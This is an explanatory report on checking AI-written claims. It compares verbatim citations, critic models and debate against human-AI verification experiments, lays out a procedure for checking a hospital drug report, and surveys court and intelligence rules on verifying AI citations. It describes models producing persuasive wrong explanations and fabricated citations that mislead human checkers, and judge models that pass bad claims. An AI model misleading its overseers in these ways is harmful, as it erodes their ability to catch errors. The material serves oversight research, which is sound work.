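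| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

With debate, human judges who hadn't read the story were almost as accurate as readers of such stories in an earlier study, who scored 89%, although this experiment used only questions that every careful reader had answered correctly. Consultants could quote from the story too, so debate's advantage over consultancy came from having an opponent. That advantage grew as the models became more persuasive, because judges became more accurate with more persuasive debaters and less accurate with more persuasive consultants.

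In the tavorine example, one debater could quote the formulary's line "adults may take up to 40 mg a day", and the software would mark it as verified because it checks only that the quote is real. A consultant could stop there, and the judge would probably believe it. In a debate, the opponent can show that the quote is selective by quoting another verified line, "In renal impairment, give no more than 20 mg a day." A judge who knows that the patient has poor kidney function can then choose correctly without reading the formulary.

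Debate works only if the debaters have the right text. If both search a 2019 formulary, they may agree on the old limit, and models that can search are often poor at noticing flawed sources. The judge in the experiment also had two answers to choose from, one of them correct, but a memo may contain errors for which nobody has proposed an alternative.

The same check can apply to the critic's own objections. *Hybrid AI Patterns* (Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle, 2026) describes software that accepts a model's statement only on evidence that a program can test. The software can check that a quote appears in the source and that the quote contains the value the model reports. The model's stated confidence doesn't count as evidence. If a critic had to meet this standard, the software could discard an objection whose quote isn't in the formulary before the pharmacist saw it. An objection that misreads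 a real quote would still get through, but the pharmacist could check it by reading a sentence or two. Objections that can't be supported by a quote, such as complaints about the memo's reasoning, would need a separate process because they include some of the critic's most useful work.

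## Citations and critique compared

A pharmacist with half an hour to check the tavorine memo could read the passages it cites or a second model's opinion of it. Several experiments have given people source text, a model's argument, or both, and measured how well they judged claims. These experiments come close to comparing citations with critique, but in most of them the model argued for an answer instead of looking for faults in one.

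### Search results and explanations

In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 people to judge 20 claims each, half of them true. The claims came from a dataset of statements based on Wikipedia and written to fool readers. One group saw only the claims. Other groups also saw ten Wikipedia paragraphs, an explanation by GPT-3.5 that included a verdict, both of these, or a pair of arguments by GPT-3.5 for and against the claim. GPT-3.5 wrote from the same ten paragraphs, so it had no evidence that people shown the paragraphs lacked.

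On average, explanations saved time without lowering accuracy. People who read them were right 74% of the time and took 1.0 minute per claim, while people who read the paragraphs were right 73% of the time and took 2.5 minutes. People who saw only the claims were right 59% of the time. The comparison between explanations and paragraphs changes when the claims are split by whether the model's explanation reached the right verdict, which it did 78% of the time.

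| What people saw | Accuracy where the explanation was right | Accuracy where the explanation was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Ten paragraphs | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Paragraphs and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Arguments for and against | 73% | 56% |

People did worse with a wrong explanation than with no help. Many said they found the explanation convincing, especially when it quoted the paragraphs, or trusted it because they knew nothing about the subject. Copying the model's verdict every time would have scored 78%, better than people scored after reading its explanations and thinking about them.

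People shown both the paragraphs and the explanation took 2.7 minutes per claim, with no clear benefit over seeing the paragraphs alone. Their accuracy was 8 points higher when the explanation was right and 11 points lower when it was wrong. Weighted by how often the explanation was right, overall accuracy was about 77% with both and 73% with the paragraphs alone, a difference that means little with 16 people in each group. Showing only the paragraphs looks safer for checking a drug dose, where accepting an error is much worse than double-checking a correct figure.

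Reading arguments for and against a claim made people much less likely to accept the model's errors, but it also made it harder for them to recognize when its verdict was correct. One false claim was that Joe Torre ranked third in baseball history for wins as a manager. The argument for the claim repeated that rank, and the argument against it gave his real rank, fifth. Both ranks were stated confidently, so a reader without a source would have to guess between them, while a reader with one quoted line from the record could tell which was right.

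In 41% of the cases where people overruled a wrong explanation, they did so because it contradicted itself. For example, GPT-3.5 rejected a claim that Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, then stated that he died in Massachusetts and was buried in the Bronx. When people also had the retrieved paragraphs, they mostly relied on those instead.

GPT-3.5 is a very old model, and a current one would be wrong less often. Fewer errors would raise the average for explanations but wouldn't necessarily help people notice the errors that remain. The figures in the last column are also imprecise because they are based on only about 70 judgments per group.

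### The whole document, three passages or an explanation

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, ran a larger experiment on a task closer to checking a memo. They gave 162 people 15 answers to questions such as where a study took place and what it found, which a model had extracted from three articles about threatened animals. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. The researchers had asked the model to generate these plausible errors, such as "Alberta, Canada" for a study in Scotland.

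One group could consult the full article, another got the three paragraphs that BM25 ranked closest to the answer, and the last got an explanation written by a small open model.

| Measure | Full article | Three paragraphs | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per judgment | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers caught (calculated) | 74% | 81% | 41% |
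| Right answers accepted (calculated) | 91% | 84% | 98% |

The differences in accuracy are small enough to be chance. The last two rows are a calculation from the reported averages, not figures from the paper. If a is the share of right answers that people accepted and c is the share of wrong answers that they caught, then

accuracy = 0.7 × a + 0.3 × c

acceptance = 0.7 × a + 0.3 × (1 − c)

Subtracting the second equation from the first and rearranging gives

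c = (accuracy − acceptance + 0.3) ÷ 0.6

For the explanation group, this is (0.808 − 0.865 + 0.3) ÷ 0.6, or about 41%. In the paper's own statistical test, too, this group caught significantly fewer wrong answers than either of the others.

This doesn't show up in overall accuracy because most of the answers were right. Suppose the same rates held for a memo with 50 claims, one of them wrong. Reading three paragraphs per claim would take about 28 minutes, with an 81% chance of catching the error and about eight false alarms. Reading explanations would take 21 minutes and raise only one false alarm, but the reader would probably miss the error. Eight false alarms are acceptable when the error is a dangerous dose. In practice, people might catch fewer errors than these rates suggest, since they tend to relax when errors are rare.

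The 41% isn't a fair estimate of what a critic can do. The researchers prompted the model to "justify why this answer is appropriate", but told participants that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it was correct. The model still objected to some wrong answers, and the researchers kept those objections. Mostly, though, participants read arguments for the answer and thought they were reading a check of it. A critic that had the article and was told to find faults would probably have helped them more. The same problem arises when someone asks a model to "explain why this is right" and treats the reply as a review.

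People with explanations, three paragraphs, or the full article were about equally accurate on short answers, such as a location. For answers that drew on several parts of the article, such as a list of threats to the animal, people with the full article did better than people with explanations. They also scored higher than people with paragraphs, but that gap wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. People with paragraphs accepted fewer of these longer answers, perhaps because the paragraphs didn't cover every item on a list and people rejected answers they couldn't confirm.

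The researchers also excluded results from people who had hardly opened the supporting material, so the figures describe readers who look at the evidence, which most readers of ordinary citations don't do.

### Quotes with and without a verdict

The most direct evidence about verbatim quotes comes from Google DeepMind. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) built a model that checks a sentence by searching the web, selecting exact quotes, reasoning about each claim and giving a verdict. They showed different parts of its work to different groups of people, who judged sentences written by Gemini. The results below are for the 280 sentences on which the model was least confident. Its verdicts on these sentences were right about 60% of the time.

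| Help given | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 67.3% |
| Search results | 68.7% |
| Search results and quotes | 73.3% |
| Search results, quotes, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% |
| Two full reports arguing for opposite verdicts | 64.9% |

Search results with quotes were the only kind of help that clearly improved accuracy over no help. The gain was six points over an unaided score of 67.3%, but a figure caption in the paper gives that score as 69.3%, which would reduce the gain to four points. The quotes raised accuracy from 71% to 79% on sentences where the model's hidden verdict was right, and did not lower it where the verdict was wrong. Adding the model's reasoning and verdicts raised accuracy to 86% where the model was right, but lowered it to significantly below the unaided level where the model was wrong.

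The opposing reports neither helped nor misled people. They contained twice as much text as any other kind of help, so people may have ignored them, and nobody had trained the model to argue both sides. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) had found much the same with arguments written by people. Judges had 90 seconds to answer a question about a story of roughly 5,000 words. Selected quotes made them more accurate, but adding arguments for both answers did not improve accuracy further. Neither experiment let one side reply to the other, and much of a debate's value might come from those replies.

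The benefit of quotes also shrank as raters gained practice. By a later round, DeepMind's unaided raters had improved from 75% to 83% on the full set of sentences. Quotes no longer made a detectable difference, and showing the model's verdict and confidence made these raters worse. A pharmacist who checks memos every week probably resembles the practiced raters more than the beginners, so a hospital shouldn't count on a six-point gain.

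Quotes still helped when people and the model split the work. Earlier, when the raters had less practice, Jain and colleagues accepted the model's verdict where it was confident and otherwise used the majority vote of raters who were given quotes. This combination was right 91.3% of the time, compared with 87.7% for the model alone.

How easily readers can reach the evidence also seems to matter. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to choose between using a model's verdict on a claim and doing more research. Participants could open two evidence documents within the page with a click, and 64% opened both for every claim. In this setting, written explanations didn't significantly change how often people accepted wrong verdicts (36% overall). But explanations did replace some of the reading, since 55% to 57% of people with them opened all the evidence,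 compared with 83% of people without them. Participants could also postpone a decision, which makes it easier to resist a bad verdict than in a true-or-false test.

### When people already know the model's answer

The person checking a memo has usually already read its conclusion. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) examines how this affects judgment. Its 192 participants each answered four hard questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. Everyone questioned GPT-3.5 in a chat before giving a final answer, and half first read the model's arguments for both possible answers.

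People who read both arguments scored 73% and the others 69%, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 75%. Reading both arguments helped on the questions the model got wrong, according to an analysis the researchers hadn't planned in advance. However, it also made people's stated probabilities less accurate on average, so they may have been worse at judging when to trust their own answers.

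Some people did expose the model's errors. The researchers examined 72 conversations in which the person was right even though the model's original answer was wrong. In 40 of them, the person drew out a contradiction, pieced together the answer from several replies, or both. In another 20, the model gave the right answer during the conversation.

The conference version of the paper (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026, in *Confirmation Bias*) centers on a longer experiment. Each of 106 freelancers worked through 48 questions on similar subjects over several weeks. For each question, they read GPT-4's answer, which was right 75% of the time, then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

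Participants each spent about 16 hours on research and ended up no more accurate than the model. The group with research questions scored 73% and the other group 74%. Experts reviewed the research questions for GPT-4's wrong answers and thought only 39% of the questions were likely to lead a non-expert toward the truth.

Doing their own research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. Many treated a failure to find contradicting evidence as confirmation. One person noted that nothing "specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and concluded that the answer must be right. Most searches will seem to support an answer if the person searching can't tell which facts would count against it.

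Reading sources may still be useful. The participants were laypeople working on specialist questions, and they chose their own searches after seeing the answer. In the experiments by Si and Jain, source text worked best when software selected it and withheld the model's verdict. Reading the quote before the critic's opinion of the claim is a sensible precaution, although none of these experiments tested that order.

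Debates with replies may do more to overcome a first impression. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), such debates raised human accuracy from 41% to 58%, while a single adviser did not improve it.

### Which errors each method can catch

Neither method is better in every case, because different kinds of errors in a memo leave different evidence. Table entries marked "experiment" rest on test results from this section or earlier ones, and those marked "reasoning" follow only from how the methods work.

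| Error | Checking the citation | Critique |
|---|---|---|
| Invented source | Yes: a program can look it up (experiment) | Only if the critic can search, since an obscure source and an invented one look alike from memory (reasoning) |
| Misread source | Usually: the passage and the claim disagree (experiment) | Often, if the critic has the source (experiment) |
| Overstated strength | Yes, if the quote includes the original wording, such as "may consider" (experiment) | Probably, if the critic has the source (reasoning) |
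| Arithmetic slip | Rarely: the quote gives the inputs but not the result (reasoning) | Usually: the critic can redo the calculation (experiment, on mathematics problems) |
| Bad inference | No: each premise can have a good quote although the conclusion doesn't follow (reasoning) | Sometimes (experiment, on code and puzzles) |
| Omission | No: there is no citation to open (reasoning) | Often for gaps in a text the critic has (experiment); otherwise only by searching (reasoning) |
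| Bad source | Partly: the citation identifies the source, but an accurate quote from it still passes (reasoning) | Sometimes, mainly when the critic assesses the source alone (experiment) |
| Forecast or judgment | Only the facts behind it (reasoning) | It can raise objections but can't show who is right (reasoning) |

A method that has been tested in an experiment may still be unreliable. When sources had been misread, CSIRO participants with passages caught about four in five wrong answers, but automated checkers can fail even when given the right text, as the system tested by Pavlíček and colleagues often did. Critics that have the source are also imperfect. In OpenAI's experiment with summaries, people missed more than half of the planted flaws even with a critic's help.

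A critic without the source does much worse on factual errors. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) asked 15 models to reproduce the fact-checking organization PolitiFact's ratings of more than 6,000 political claims. Working from memory, the standard models had F1 scores of about 0.1 to 0.3, averaged over the six possible ratings, where 1 is perfect. Extra reasoning helped little, and web search helped moderately. With summaries of PolitiFact's articles, the best model reached 0.90. That score overstates how well the method works, because the summaries included PolitiFact's verdict and the model often only had to find and repeat it. The models tested are also well behind current ones.

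A citation helps a reader catch a bad source only if the reader can see where the passage came from and can judge that source. Warren and colleagues left out the names of their sources, and some participants then treated statistics as a sign of quality. By that standard, an invented number in a forum post would make the post look more reliable. The memo should show the publisher and date beside each quote.

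### Inference, omission and judgment

The errors that are hardest to catch with citations tend to be in the part of the memo that the doctor acts on. Suppose the memo correctly states, with quotes that fully support it, that the maximum dose of tavorine for this patient is 20 mg a day and that a common antibiotic doubles the drug's level in the blood. It then concludes that the patient can take 20 mg a day along with the antibiotic, which is dangerous because the antibiotic would raise the drug to the level that 40 mg would produce without it.

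A strict citation check would flag the conclusion, since no passage states it, but it would also flag the much safer conclusion that the patient should take half the usual maximum. The check can show that a sentence is an inference, but not whether the inference is good. A critic can point to the doubling and work out its effect in one line that the pharmacist can verify. But the critic might instead accept the memo's framing and confirm only that 20 mg doesn't exceed the limit, as critics often did with wrong solutions to puzzles.

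A critic that has the whole formulary entry can check all of it and list what the memo leaves out, such as the antibiotic warning, with a quote for each omission. If the warning appears only in a recent case report, the critic has to find it among millions of papers. Failing to find a warning there is weak evidence that none exists, and a reader can easily make the same mistake as Recchia's participants and take the critic's silence as agreement.

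A forecast can pass a citation check without any evidence that it will come true. If an industry report predicts that tavorine will replace an older drug within five years, a memo can repeat the prediction and quote it exactly. The claim then has full support under the "according to" test, but the quote shows only that somebody made the prediction. The memo should attribute the forecast in its text and cite the evidence behind it, such as past rates of adoption for similar drugs.

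Two careful doctors could accept every cited fact and still disagree about whether "the benefits outweigh the risks for this patient", because they differ on how much a side effect matters. A critic can help by making the strongest case for the other choice, or by identifying the one assumption that, if changed, would reverse the recommendation. It is hard to measure whether this helps people judge better, because there is no known answer to score them against, as there was in the debate experiments. The prescribing doctor has to weigh the objections, ideally with the patient.

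## Checking a high-stakes report step by step

Suppose a hospital committee has to decide whether to make tavorine its standard treatment. A model has written a report with 120 claims, each with a citation and a quote, and the chief pharmacist has to sign it. Automated checks, critics and human readers catch different errors, so it makes sense to use all three and to save the pharmacist's time for the claims that could do the most harm. One reasonable order is:

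1. Split the report into separate claims.
2. Rank the claims by the harm an error would do.
3. Run the mechanical checks on every citation.
4. Have a judge model compare each claim with its quote.
5. Repair or delete the claims that fail.
6. Have a critic look for omissions and bad inferences.
7. Read the sources for the gravest claims.
8. Read the sources for a random sample of the rest.
9. Record who checked each claim and how.

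The experiments described earlier support many of these steps, but they tested them separately, so the order is a matter of judgment.

### Split and rank the claims

A model can draft the list of claims, but a person should compare it with the report, because nobody will check a claim that isn't on the list. The summary needs the most care because it may be the only part the committee reads, and it can state a cautious claim from the body more strongly. A sentence that gives both the maximum dose and the antibiotic warning should become two claims, so that the checker doesn't find a good quote for the dose and overlook that the warning has none.

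Each claim should also be labeled as a fact, inference, assumption or judgment. *Analytic Standards* (ICD 203), a 2015 directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, similarly requires US intelligence analysts to distinguish the information they collected from their own assumptions and judgments. If a conclusion depends on an assumption, they should state the assumption and explain what would follow if it were wrong. In the tavorine report, a crucial assumption might be that the patients in the drug's trials were about as ill as the hospital's own. The directive also gives words for likelihood fixed meanings, so "likely" means a 55% to 80% chance.

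The pharmacist then sorts the claims by asking whether a false claim could hurt a patient or change the committee's decision. Suppose the answer is yes for 20 of the 120. A dose in a footnote belongs in this group even if it looks normal, because a wrong dose could hurt a patient. It's best to sort the claims before running any checks, since a claim that has passed a check is easy to dismiss as minor.

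### Run the automated checks

A program confirms that every cited source exists and every quote matches its source. It can also compare each document's edition with a list of current editions, which would catch the outdated 40 mg limit that passed the citation checks in the earlier example.

Suppose all 120 claims pass, some after corrections, but 30 (25%) lack full support. GPT-5.4 had a share close to this in the Johns Hopkins study of clinical answers. The judge model catches 90% of those 30 claims and wrongly flags 10% of the other 90.

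| | Bad claims | Sound claims | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the report | 30 | 90 | 120 |
| Flagged by the judge | 27 | 9 | 36 |
| Passed by the judge | 3 | 81 | 84 |

The share of bad claims falls from 25% in the whole report to about 4% among the claims the judge passes. But many real judges perform worse than this one. At the rates in Goo and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o would flag about 76 of the 120 claims and still pass two or three bad ones, so the hospital should measure its own judge's error rates first.

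A claim should pass only if the judge model explicitly passes it. Handschuh and colleagues recommend recording a failed call, a badly formatted reply, an unclear verdict and a genuine "unknown" as four different results. Otherwise a claim could pass because the judge model timed out.

They also describe taking the strictest of several verdicts. If two judges had the error rates above and made their mistakes independently, together they would pass 0.3 bad claims on average instead of three, and wrongly flag 17 sound ones instead of nine. The real gain would be smaller, because models often make the same mistakes.

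### Repair what fails

Someone now reads the 36 flagged claims beside their quotes and finds that nine are sound. The other 27 need a longer quote, narrower wording or a label such as "inferred", and some will have to be deleted. A longer quote may fix many of them, as it did in the Johns Hopkins study.

Deleting a claim that fails a citation check can do harm. If the antibiotic warning fails because its quote is too short, deleting it would improve the report's citation recall but endanger patients. ODNI similarly tells analysts not to avoid difficult judgments just to reduce the risk of being wrong.

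Repaired claims should go back through the automated checks, but a model shouldn't keep rewriting a claim until it passes. If the judge wrongly passes 10% of bad versions, independently each time, the chance that at least one of five bad versions passes is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%. After one or two failed repairs, a person should take over.

### Bring in a critic

The critic receives the repaired report and the full sources. It should look for omissions that would change the decision and conclusions that don't follow from the evidence, and support every objection with a quote. For an omission, it quotes the source. For a bad inference, it quotes the report's premises and conclusion and explains in a sentence why the conclusion doesn't follow. Software can discard objections whose quotes don't match the source or report, and the pharmacist can read the remaining quotes before the critic's arguments.

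Under ICD 203, analysts should also assess plausible alternatives, especially when a judgment is very uncertain. For the tavorine report, the critic could make the strongest case for keeping the current drug. Any claim the pharmacist adds in response needs the same checks as the others.

### Decide which sources to read

The judge passed 84 claims, three of them bad. Suppose the pharmacist has time to read the sources for 28 of these and picks them at random. That leaves 56 unread, and the chance that all three bad claims are among them is

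(56 ÷ 84) × (55 ÷ 83) × (54 ÷ 82) ≈ 0.29

The sample therefore has about a 71% chance of containing at least one bad claim, but only about a 3% chance of containing all three. The chances of finding them are this high only if the pharmacist recognizes every bad claim in the sample. If the pharmacist caught only 81% of them, like the CSIRO participants who read three paragraphs, the chance of finding at least one would fall to about 61%.

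In practice the pharmacist doesn't know how many bad claims there are. If the 28 readings turn up none, a shortcut called the rule of three gives an upper limit. If a share p of the claims were bad, the chance of finding none in 28 would be roughly (1 − p)^28. Setting this to 5% gives

p ≈ 3 ÷ 28 ≈ 11%

The pharmacist can be about 95% confident that no more than 11% of the 84 claims, or about nine, are bad. This rule slightly overstates the limit because it doesn't account for the sample being a third of all the claims; an exact calculation gives seven. Several claims could still be bad even though the sample was clean. Lowering the limit to 1% by this rule would require checking 300 claims and finding no bad ones, but the report has only 84.

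If the sample turns up a bad claim, it makes sense to read the other 56. With three bad claims among the 84, a careful reader would have to do this 71% of the time and would read about 68 claims on average. Sampling therefore saves little work unless the judge has already removed nearly all the errors.

The choice of claims to check must also be random. A pharmacist who picks the claims that look doubtful may find more errors, but can't use the rule of three to draw conclusions about the rest.

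Sampling isn't good enough for the most serious claims, where even one error is too many. A wrong dose that the judge missed has only a one-in-three chance of being among the 28 claims sampled. The pharmacist should read the source for every such claim, whatever the judge's verdict. If the judge flagged six of the 20 most serious claims, the other 14 are among the 84 it didn't flag. Reading all 14 leaves time to sample 14 of the remaining 70.

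Suppose one of the three missed errors is grave and two are minor. The table compares the two ways of spending 28 readings.

| | 28 at random | All 14 grave claims and 14 others |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of reading the grave error | 33% | 100% |
| Chance of reading at least one minor error | 56% | 36% |

Ranking the claims first ensures that the pharmacist reads those where an error would be grave, though it makes finding a minor error less likely. A second reader is also worthwhile for the grave claims. If each reader misses 19% of errors independently, both will miss a given error less than 4% of the time. The pharmacist should confirm a maximum dose in a second, independent source.

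### Keep a record

The record should list each claim with its rank, quote, verdicts, any repairs, and the name of whoever read its source. It should also include the pharmacist's reason for rejecting any of the critic's objections. For the automated checks, Handschuh and colleagues store every model answer with its date, model, prompt and inputs, so another person can audit or replay the run.

The committee also needs to know which claims no person checked against the sources. In this example, people read the sources for 64 claims: 36 flagged ones, 14 grave ones and 14 from the sample. The other 56 had only the automated checks, and the pharmacist should state that above the signature.

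### How existing rules compare

The rules for US intelligence analysts are the closest existing model for this procedure. ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products* (ICD 206) requires a citation whenever a specific part of the analysis depends on a source. The citation should point to the most original suitable source, and analysts must describe anything about its quality that matters to the judgment, such as its age or possible bias. They must keep a copy of any source that might change or disappear, usually for at least a year. ICD 206 also strongly encourages a summary of the strengths and weaknesses of the sources as a whole, which would be useful in the tavorine report.

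In an emergency, analysts can publish without full sourcing, but they must reissue the analysis with its sources within 30 days. A hospital could use a similar rule for urgent decisions, as long as the first version of the report states which claims nobody has checked.

Neither directive requires verbatim quotes or a second person to compare every citation with its claim before publication, perhaps because the officials who wrote them expected analysts to have read the sources they cited. Nobody can assume this when a model writes the report, so the procedure for the tavorine report needs checks that the directives leave out.

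Newer rules deal with AI directly. ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) keeps staff responsible for any analysis that draws on AI and requires that they be able to challenge and reject the AI's findings. A 2024 standard on public and commercial sources treats an AI tool as a source in its own right. Pangea Research explains that analysts must cite the tool in enough detail for a reader to judge what it contributed, because a different model version or prompt can change the result. The directives may change, since an archived list, ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directives*, includes ICD 203 and 206 but notes that the intelligence community's policies are under review.

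Analysts outside the US government have similar duties. IALEIA's *Intelligence Analysis Standards* (2026), from an international association of law enforcement analysts, requires them to verify all data, or have someone else do so, before treating it as accurate. It also requires AI-assisted work to be reproducible and open to audit.

Court rules cover less of the analysis but are stricter about citations. In November 2026 the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court in Denver, adopted a rule that lawyers and people representing themselves must certify that a human has verified every cited authority and quotation. Henderson (2026) reports in *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule* that from January 2027 the court can strike a filing or dismiss an appeal over a violation. A lawyer there can't rely on checking only a sample of citations or on a judge model, although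 both could still help find errors before the human check.

Other courts have set similar duties:

- **Florida:** Anyone who signs a filing represents that its legal authorities "exist and are accurately cited", under the Supreme Court of Florida's *Amendments to Florida Rule of General Practice and Judicial Administration 2.515* (2026).
- **Connecticut:** Filers must independently verify all citations, legal authorities and evidence that generative AI produces, according to Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings*.
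- **New York:** Lawyers don't have to disclose that they used AI, but they must verify every citation and document it, according to The Professions Cloud's *New York Courts' AI Guide for Attorneys* (2026).
- **New South Wales:** If a lawyer uses AI to prepare written submissions, the submissions themselves must confirm that every citation exists, is accurate and is relevant to the case. Civil Justice Council's *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026) summarizes this rule.

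Pennsylvania may also adopt a verification rule. A committee that advises its supreme court is considering one, according to the Altoona Mirror's *State may require court filers to verify AI citations* (2026).

Courts disagree more about disclosure. A federal judge's order in the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado, *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence (“AI”) in Court Filings* (2025), requires every filing to state whether anyone used generative AI to prepare it. The Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil justice in England and Wales, proposes no such requirement for documents that set out a party's case, provided a named lawyer takes responsibility for them. It would require a declaration essentially only when AI has generated evidence.

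The Council's approach to ordinary documents seems more sensible. Readers can't tell which claims are wrong from a statement that a model helped write the report, and such statements will mean less as AI becomes part of most software. A record of who checked each claim is more useful.

Professional duties also apply even without a specific rule on AI. In August 2026, a tribunal in England struck off a registered foreign lawyer whose AI-assisted submissions and correspondence cited nonexistent cases. Lee (2026), in *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations*, notes that nobody alleged dishonesty, but the lawyer had used AI again after the first errors were discovered.

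### When it costs more than working without a model

The procedure takes time, and sometimes it takes more than it saves. A rough estimate is

minutes per claim = fixed time ÷ number of claims + checking time + share needing repair × repair time

The fixed time covers setting up the checks, dealing with the critic's objections and keeping the record. As an invented example, suppose this takes two hours, the average claim takes four minutes to check, and 25% of claims need a 20-minute repair. Suppose also that researching and writing a claim without a model takes 30 minutes, or eight minutes for an expert in the subject.

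| Situation | Minutes per claim with a model | Minutes per claim without |
|---|---|---|
| 120-claim report on an unfamiliar subject | 1 + 4 + 5 = 10 | 30 |
| Five-claim memo on an unfamiliar subject | 24 + 4 + 5 = 33 | 30 |
| 120-claim report by an expert | 1 + 4 + 5 = 10 | 8 |
| 120 grave claims that each take 25 minutes to check | 1 + 25 + 5 = 31 | 30 |

Using the model saves about 40 hours on the long report about an unfamiliar subject, but takes slightly longer than working without it in the other three cases. The comparison understates the model's benefit a little, because people make mistakes too and a report written without a model should also be checked.

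The formula also leaves out claims that can't be settled from a single passage. Checking these takes nearly as long as researching them. If the committee's decision depends mainly on such claims, someone has to read most of the sources anyway, and it may be better for them to write the analysis without a model and then use a model to find problems with it.
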